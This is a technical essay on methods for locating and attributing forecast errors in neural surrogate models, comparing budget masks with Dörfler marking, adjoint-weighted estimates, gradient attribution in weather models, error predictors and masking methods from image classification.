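Scoring the mask on the baseline's error and changing the masked velocities require no new training. Anyone with the trained models and the test runs could do both before deciding whether the refits and planted forces are worth the effort.

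## Can a mask tied to error also show what causes the error?

A mask trained only to collect error can't show what caused it. Other methods can trace part of an error to its source, and most of them leave the forecast unchanged, so they can't improve their score by adding errors to it. This table compares them with the budget mask:

| Method | What it marks | Can it change the forecast? | What it needs in use |
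|---|---|---|---|
| Budget mask | Nodes with much of the forecast error | Yes, the model uses the mask | One run of a larger model |
| Dörfler marking | Cells with most of the estimated error | Only if the mesh is then refined | An error estimate for every cell |
| Adjoint-weighted estimate | Cells whose inaccuracy affects a chosen result | Only if the mesh is then refined | The equations and one extra linear solve |
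| Gradient of the forecast error | Inputs that would change the error | No | The true outcome and one backward pass |
| Separate error predictor | Nodes with high expected error | No | A small extra network |
| Self-adaptive weights | Training points with stubborn errors | Yes, by reducing errors there | Nothing, as they exist only in training |
| Failure attribution | Parts of the input that would correct the answer | No | The true answer and many runs of the model |
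| Prediction-preserving mask | Parts of the input that are enough for the answer | No | One run of a second network |

### Fixing the error share or the mask size

Engineers who refine meshes often choose the share of error first and let the size of the marked area follow. This is Dörfler marking, named after a 1996 paper by Dörfler on the finite element method, which solves an equation over a mesh of small cells. Pfeiler and Praetorius (2019), in *Dörfler marking with minimal cardinality is a linear complexity problem*, describe a program that repeats four steps: it solves the equation, estimates the error in each cell, marks some cells, and refines them. If $\eta_T$ is the estimated error in cell T, the marked set M has to satisfy

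$$\theta\sum_{T}\eta_T^2\;\le\;\sum_{T\in M}\eta_T^2$$

The user picks θ, between 0 and 1. With θ = 0.6, the marked cells must hold at least 60% of the total squared error. The program can find the smallest such set by marking cells in order from largest error to smallest until the marked cells reach 60%.

A budget-mask model does the reverse by fixing the number of nodes and optimizing for a high share of the error. The difference is visible when the error becomes more or less concentrated. Here are three sets of errors on a strip of ten nodes. Each set adds up to 10, and the two-node mask is the best possible one.

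| Squared errors | Share held by a two-node mask | Nodes marked with θ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| The strip from the first section | 0.60 | 2 |
| 1 at every node | 0.20 | 6 |
| 9.1 at one node, 0.1 at the others | 0.92 | 1 |

The size of a Dörfler mask reflects how spread out the error is. But like a budget mask, a Dörfler mask doesn't show how large the total error is.

The rule also needs an error estimate for each node, but the budget-mask module's scores only rank the nodes. A score of 0.8 doesn't mean twice as much error as a score of 0.4, so the program couldn't use the scores to calculate when the marked nodes account for 60% of the error.

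Dörfler's own procedure doesn't always find the smallest set. To avoid sorting, it lowers a threshold in steps and marks the cells whose error is above it. Pfeiler and Praetorius point out that if all cells have the same error, it marks the whole mesh for any θ. They give an algorithm that always finds the smallest set, in time proportional to the number of cells.

A solver that marks where its error is can reduce that error by refining the mesh there. According to *Data Oscillation and Convergence of Adaptive FEM*, Dörfler proved for the Poisson equation, which describes steady heat flow among other things, that repeated marking and refinement reduces the error at a steady rate until it reaches a chosen tolerance, if the first mesh is fine enough. No such result exists for budget masks. Adding cells to a surrogate's mesh could make its forecast worse, because the trained network may never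 have handled such an input.

### Weighting each error by its effect

The largest local errors may hardly affect the result an engineer wants. Someone computing the drag on a cylinder, for example, can tolerate a poor solution far downstream. Becker and Rannacher's survey, *An optimal control approach to a posteriori error estimation* (2001), therefore multiplies each local error by a weight for its effect on the chosen result. Rannacher, in *Adaptive Finite Element Methods for Partial Differential Equations*, gives the formula as

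$$|J(u)-J(u_h)|\;\approx\;\sum_K \rho_K\,\omega_K$$

Here u is the exact solution, $u_h$ is the computed one, and J is the chosen result, such as the drag. The residual $\rho_K$ measures how badly the computed solution fails to satisfy the equation in cell K. The weight $\omega_K$ measures how strongly a residual in that cell affects J. With invented numbers for three cells:

| Cell | Residual | Weight | Contribution to the error in the drag |
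|---|---|---|---|
| Far downstream | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Just in front of the cylinder | 0.1 | 2 | 0.20 |
| Beside the cylinder | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 |

The downstream cell has by far the largest residual but accounts for only 3% of the estimated error in the drag. A mask based on residuals alone would mark that cell first.

The weights come from solving an adjoint problem, which works backwards from the result to all the cells at once. Otherwise, the engineer would have to disturb each cell in turn and rerun the simulation each time. According to Rannacher, the extra work is a single linear solve, which usually takes much less computation than solving the nonlinear flow equations.

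In Rannacher's drag example, the program refined the mesh until it was about eight times its initial size, and the error in the drag fell from 1.5% to 0.1%. The estimated error was always too large, by at most a factor of about two. In a second example, which adjusted the pressure at two outlets to minimise drag, the weighted method used a mesh one-fifteenth the size of the one used in uniform refinement and got nearly the same answer.

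This method can trace an error to its source only when the source is the mesh, because it assumes the equation is correct. If the equation leaves out a heater, the computed temperature can have a residual of zero in every cell and still be wrong. The formula is also approximate for nonlinear problems. *Dual Weighted Residual-driven adaptive mesh refinement to enhance biomechanical simulations* (2025), which applies it to large elastic deformations, leaves the higher-order terms out of its program.

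Residuals can also reveal a trained network's errors if the equation is known. *Learning inadequacy of Bayesian neural operators for PDE-constrained inference and design* (2026) computes one Newton correction to the prediction of a network with fixed weights. This correction is the change that would remove the residual if the equation were linear, and its size estimates the error. A theorem bounds how far off the estimate can be when the prediction is close enough to the true solution.

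This would be hard for the step flow because the surrogate of Barwey and colleagues provides neither the pressure nor the flow between snapshots. An engineer would have to reconstruct both before computing a useful residual.

### Tracing forecast errors to the starting weather

A trained network doesn't need a separately written adjoint. The backward pass that computes how the loss changes with each weight during training can continue to the inputs while the weights stay frozen. *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP* notes that this pass is equivalent to the adjoint models that weather centres use to fit a forecast's starting state to observations.

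In the earlier pipe example, the forecast at cell 4 is a copy of the input at cell 3, and it is 3 when the true temperature is 4. With E as the total squared error and $x_3$ as the input at cell 3,

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial x_3}=2(3-4)=-2$$

The gradient is zero for every input except the one that the bad forecast depends on. It correctly identifies that input, but not the heater that caused the error.

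Perkan and colleagues used the sum of absolute errors for their maps of Hurricane Ian, so every wrong value contributes a gradient of the same size, however large the miss. Squared errors would give larger misses more influence. Their map suggested that a stronger westerly wind south of the Caribbean islands and a weaker one to the north would have improved the forecast, as if the jet stream should have started slightly farther south. This doesn't prove that the starting data were wrong.

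Gradients and interventions can also disagree. Perkan and colleagues found that correcting the tropics had little effect on mid-latitude forecasts, yet their gradients showed that errors in the eight-day forecast between about 40 and 50 degrees north were sensitive to tropical humidity. They suggest that the mid-latitudes and polar regions had more influence than the tropics. A gradient also gives the effect of any small change, not just changes that correct the model's actual errors.

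Vonich and Hakim tried to separate errors in the starting state from faults in GraphCast. They first adjusted the starting state and the model's weights together, using a penalty to control how much each could change. Across 36 starting dates, the error in the height of the 500-hectopascal surface fell by 74% when nearly all of the correction came from the weights, by about 80% with a balanced mix, and by 77% when nearly all of it came from the starting state. Because these reductions were similar, the forecasts alone gave almost no reason to prefer one explanation over another.

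They then used Pangu-Weather as a referee. The program accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved both models' forecasts. Otherwise, it could adjust only GraphCast's weights. The reductions in error were:

| Forecast | Without the referee | With the referee |
|---|---|---|
| GraphCast, adjusted starting state only | 79% | 31% |
| Pangu-Weather, same starting state | 14% | 21% |
| GraphCast, adjusted state and weights | Not applicable | 75% |

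Checking against a second model probably removed many of the changes that only compensated for GraphCast's own faults. This is the best evidence here that a method can partly separate the causes of a forecast error. The separation is incomplete, though. Without the adjusted starting state, the adjusted weights improved forecasts by only 7% on the first day and made them 9% worse on the fifth. Vonich and Hakim also point out that this check could miss errors that both models share.

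The method takes a lot of computation, with up to 400 rounds of adjustment for each starting date, and it requires a record of the weather that followed. Researchers can use it to investigate a failed forecast but not to warn anyone beforehand.

### Predicting the error without changing the forecast

An engineer who only wants a warning can train a separate network to predict the surrogate's error. In *Learning Loss for Active Learning*, Yoo and Kweon (2019) attached a small network to an image model and trained the small network to predict the model's loss on each image. People could then label the images with the highest predicted losses. Yoo and Kweon trained both networks together, so training the error predictor could also affect the layers the networks shared.

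Freezing the surrogate before training the error predictor prevents this. The predictor takes the surrogate's features as input and learns the squared error at each node, but its output never enters the forecast, so it can't improve its training score by making the forecast worse. Its predictions also have a scale, so Dörfler marking can turn them into a mask that grows when the expected errors spread out. In *Error-Driven Graph Augmentation*, by contrast, the predicted errors affect the forecast because the surrogate uses them to place edges.

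*Hybrid Neural World Models* (2026) gets an error map without training a second network. It makes a forecast for time T in one step and again in two half-length steps, then measures the disagreement in each cell:

$$\hat e(s,T)=\big\lVert f(s,T)-f\big(f(s,T/2),\,T/2\big)\big\rVert$$

Here s is the current state and f is the surrogate. Berger and Colella's mesh-refinement program made much the same comparison.

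Under suitable conditions, if each forecast's error is at most ε and the true system multiplies a difference between two states by at most L over the half-step, the long forecast and the two successive half-steps disagree by at most ε(2 + L). The long forecast and the second half-step each contribute up to ε, and the first half-step's error grows to at most Lε. With ε = 0.01 and L = 3, a disagreement above 0.05 would therefore prove that at least one forecast had an error above 0.01.

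A small disagreement between the one-step and two-step forecasts proves much less. The pipe model ignores the heater in both, so its forecasts agree exactly even though both are wrong. The surrogate also has to be trained on several step lengths, or the comparison gives only noise. The step-flow surrogate was trained on just one, so it would need retraining.

*Hybrid Neural World Models* uses the disagreement only after training. It reports that other models, trained to make the two answers agree, ended up predicting no change, because a forecast of no change always agrees with itself. Budget masks carry a similar risk, since an error measure that works well on a finished model can stop working once the model is trained to improve its score on it.

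### Giving difficult points more weight

Self-adaptive weights also seek out large errors during training, but they push the model to reduce them. McClenny and Braga-Neto (2020) developed them for physics-informed networks, which learn to satisfy an equation at a set of chosen points. Every point has its own trainable weight $w_i$. In its simplest form, the loss is

$$\sum_i w_i r_i^2$$

where $r_i$ is the residual at point i. Training changes the network to lower this loss and the weights to raise it. The loss rises with $w_i$ at a rate of $r_i^2$, so the weights grow fastest where the residuals are largest. If two points have squared residuals of 4 and 1, weights that both start at 1 become 1.4 and 1.1 after one update with a step size of 0.1. The network then has more reason to fix the first point.

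Self-adaptive weights and the budget term both single out the places where the error is worst, but self-adaptive weights increase the penalty for errors there, while the budget term reduces it.

A map of self-adaptive weights would still be a poor error map for the finished model. If the first point's residual later falls to zero, its weight stays at 1.4 or higher, so the map shows where errors used to be large. Each weight also belongs to one training point, so the method can't produce a mask for a new flow.

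### Correcting a wrong answer by hiding part of the input

Researchers can sometimes test what misled an image classifier by hiding part of the picture. In *Less is More*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2025) divide a misclassified image into pieces and search for a small set that is enough on its own for the classifier to give the right answer. Their search method, LIMA, adds one piece at a time, mainly favouring pieces that support the correct class when shown alone and reduce support for it when removed.

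Each method's score was the highest confidence in the correct class that it could reach by revealing at most a quarter of the input. The comparison methods include an earlier version of LIMA.

| Classifier and data | Best comparison method | LIMA |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, photographs | 27% | 64% |
| ImageBind, photographs | 44% | 66% |
| LanguageBind, photographs | 21% | 54% |
| QuiltNet, lung tissue | 50% | 62% |
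| ImageBind, sounds | 1% | 10% |

For many of the photographs, then, the classifier could recognise the object from part of the picture but misclassified it when given the rest. In the examples Chen and colleagues show, confidence in the wrong class rose again as the search revealed more pieces. They call the selected regions counterfactual evidence and explicitly avoid calling them causes.

The scores should be read with some caution because the search is given the correct class and selects whatever pieces raise the classifier's confidence in it. A good control would run the same search for a random wrong class. If the classifier became similarly confident in that class, the selected pieces would mostly show how easily it can be steered. The search is also slow. With 49 pieces, it can take 1,660 runs of the classifier per image, or about 9 seconds for CLIP and 200 seconds for LanguageBind.

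For a surrogate, correcting wrong velocities would probably be more useful than hiding correct ones, because the inputs after the first rollout step contain errors and the solver has the correct values. An engineer could replace one patch of the forecast at rollout step 10 with the solver's velocities, continue to rollout step 20, and measure how much the error behind the step falls. If correcting a patch upstream removes most of that error, the earlier errors in that patch were a major cause. Repeating this for many patches would give a map of causes, though the patches may interact, so their separate effects may not add up to the total.

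### Preserving an answer

Other methods train a mask to keep the model's answer the same. In *What You See is What You Classify*, Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022) freeze an image classifier, so its original answer can't change, and train a second network to draw masks for it. Their four-part loss trains the second network to draw small, smooth masks that let the classifier name the right objects from the visible part of the image and leave it as uncertain as possible when it receives only the hidden part. Once trained, the second network draws each mask in a single run.

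Stalder and colleagues train with the true labels rather than the classifier's predictions. This makes little difference if the classifier is nearly always right on the training images, as they assume. When the classifier is wrong, the mask learns to show what would support the correct answer, and the evidence behind the mistake may be elsewhere in the image. They acknowledge that the classifier's predictions might be a better target if it makes many false detections.

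Berman, Merritt and colleagues (2026), in *What You Read is What You Classify*, adapted this loss to a model that identifies which group of organisms a DNA sequence comes from. Their masks have values between 0 and 1, which shrink the numbers representing each short piece of DNA. Accuracy depended heavily on these intermediate values:

| Input | Accuracy, four broad groups | Accuracy, 1,878 genera |
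|---|---|---|
| Whole sequence | 99% | 72% |
| With the mask | 98% | 70% |
| With mask values rounded to 0 or 1 | 76% | 41% |
| With the mask inverted | 47% | 6% |

The unrounded mask preserved the answers almost perfectly, but partly because pieces with low values still passed on information. It also kept many pieces, with 67% of its values above 0.5. The inverted mask did better than the 25% expected from guessing among four groups, so the pieces it left most visible had some relevance. A mask published in yes-or-no form should be tested in that form, because it can be much less accurate than the graded mask it was made from.

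### One mask or two?

A prediction-preserving loss could also work for a surrogate. Suppose an engineer wants to know what the forecast in an area A depends on. The mask M could minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_r\left[\sum_{i\in A}\big\lVert F_i(x)-F_i(x_{\bar M\leftarrow r})\big\rVert^2\right]+\mu\,|M|$$

As before, r stands for the values that replace the unmasked velocities. $F_i$ is the frozen surrogate's forecast at node i, |M| is the number of marked nodes, and μ sets the penalty for marking more. The true next snapshot doesn't appear in this loss, so the mask doesn't depend on whether the forecast is right.

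In the pipe, if A is cell 4, this loss marks cell 3 and the budget term marks cell 4, so a one-cell mask can satisfy only one of them. A two-cell mask trained on both could mark cells 3 and 4, but the user wouldn't know which cell had the error and which one the forecast depended on.

Using two masks avoids this confusion, and the first can help define the second. A separate predictor estimates the frozen surrogate's error, and Dörfler marking selects the area A that contains, say, 60% of the estimated error. A backward pass then shows which current velocities most affect the forecast in A. One pass gives the gradient of a single number, so the engineer would first have to summarise the forecast, for instance by its average streamwise velocity in A. Both masks would be available before the true outcome and would take little more computation than the forecast.

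If the predictor had learned where the pipe model fails, the first map would mark cell 4 and the second would mark cell 3, but neither would reveal the heater. To find it, the engineer would need the true temperatures and a reason to suspect the model rather than its input. A second model that includes heat sources could provide that reason if it forecast cell 4 correctly from the same starting temperatures.
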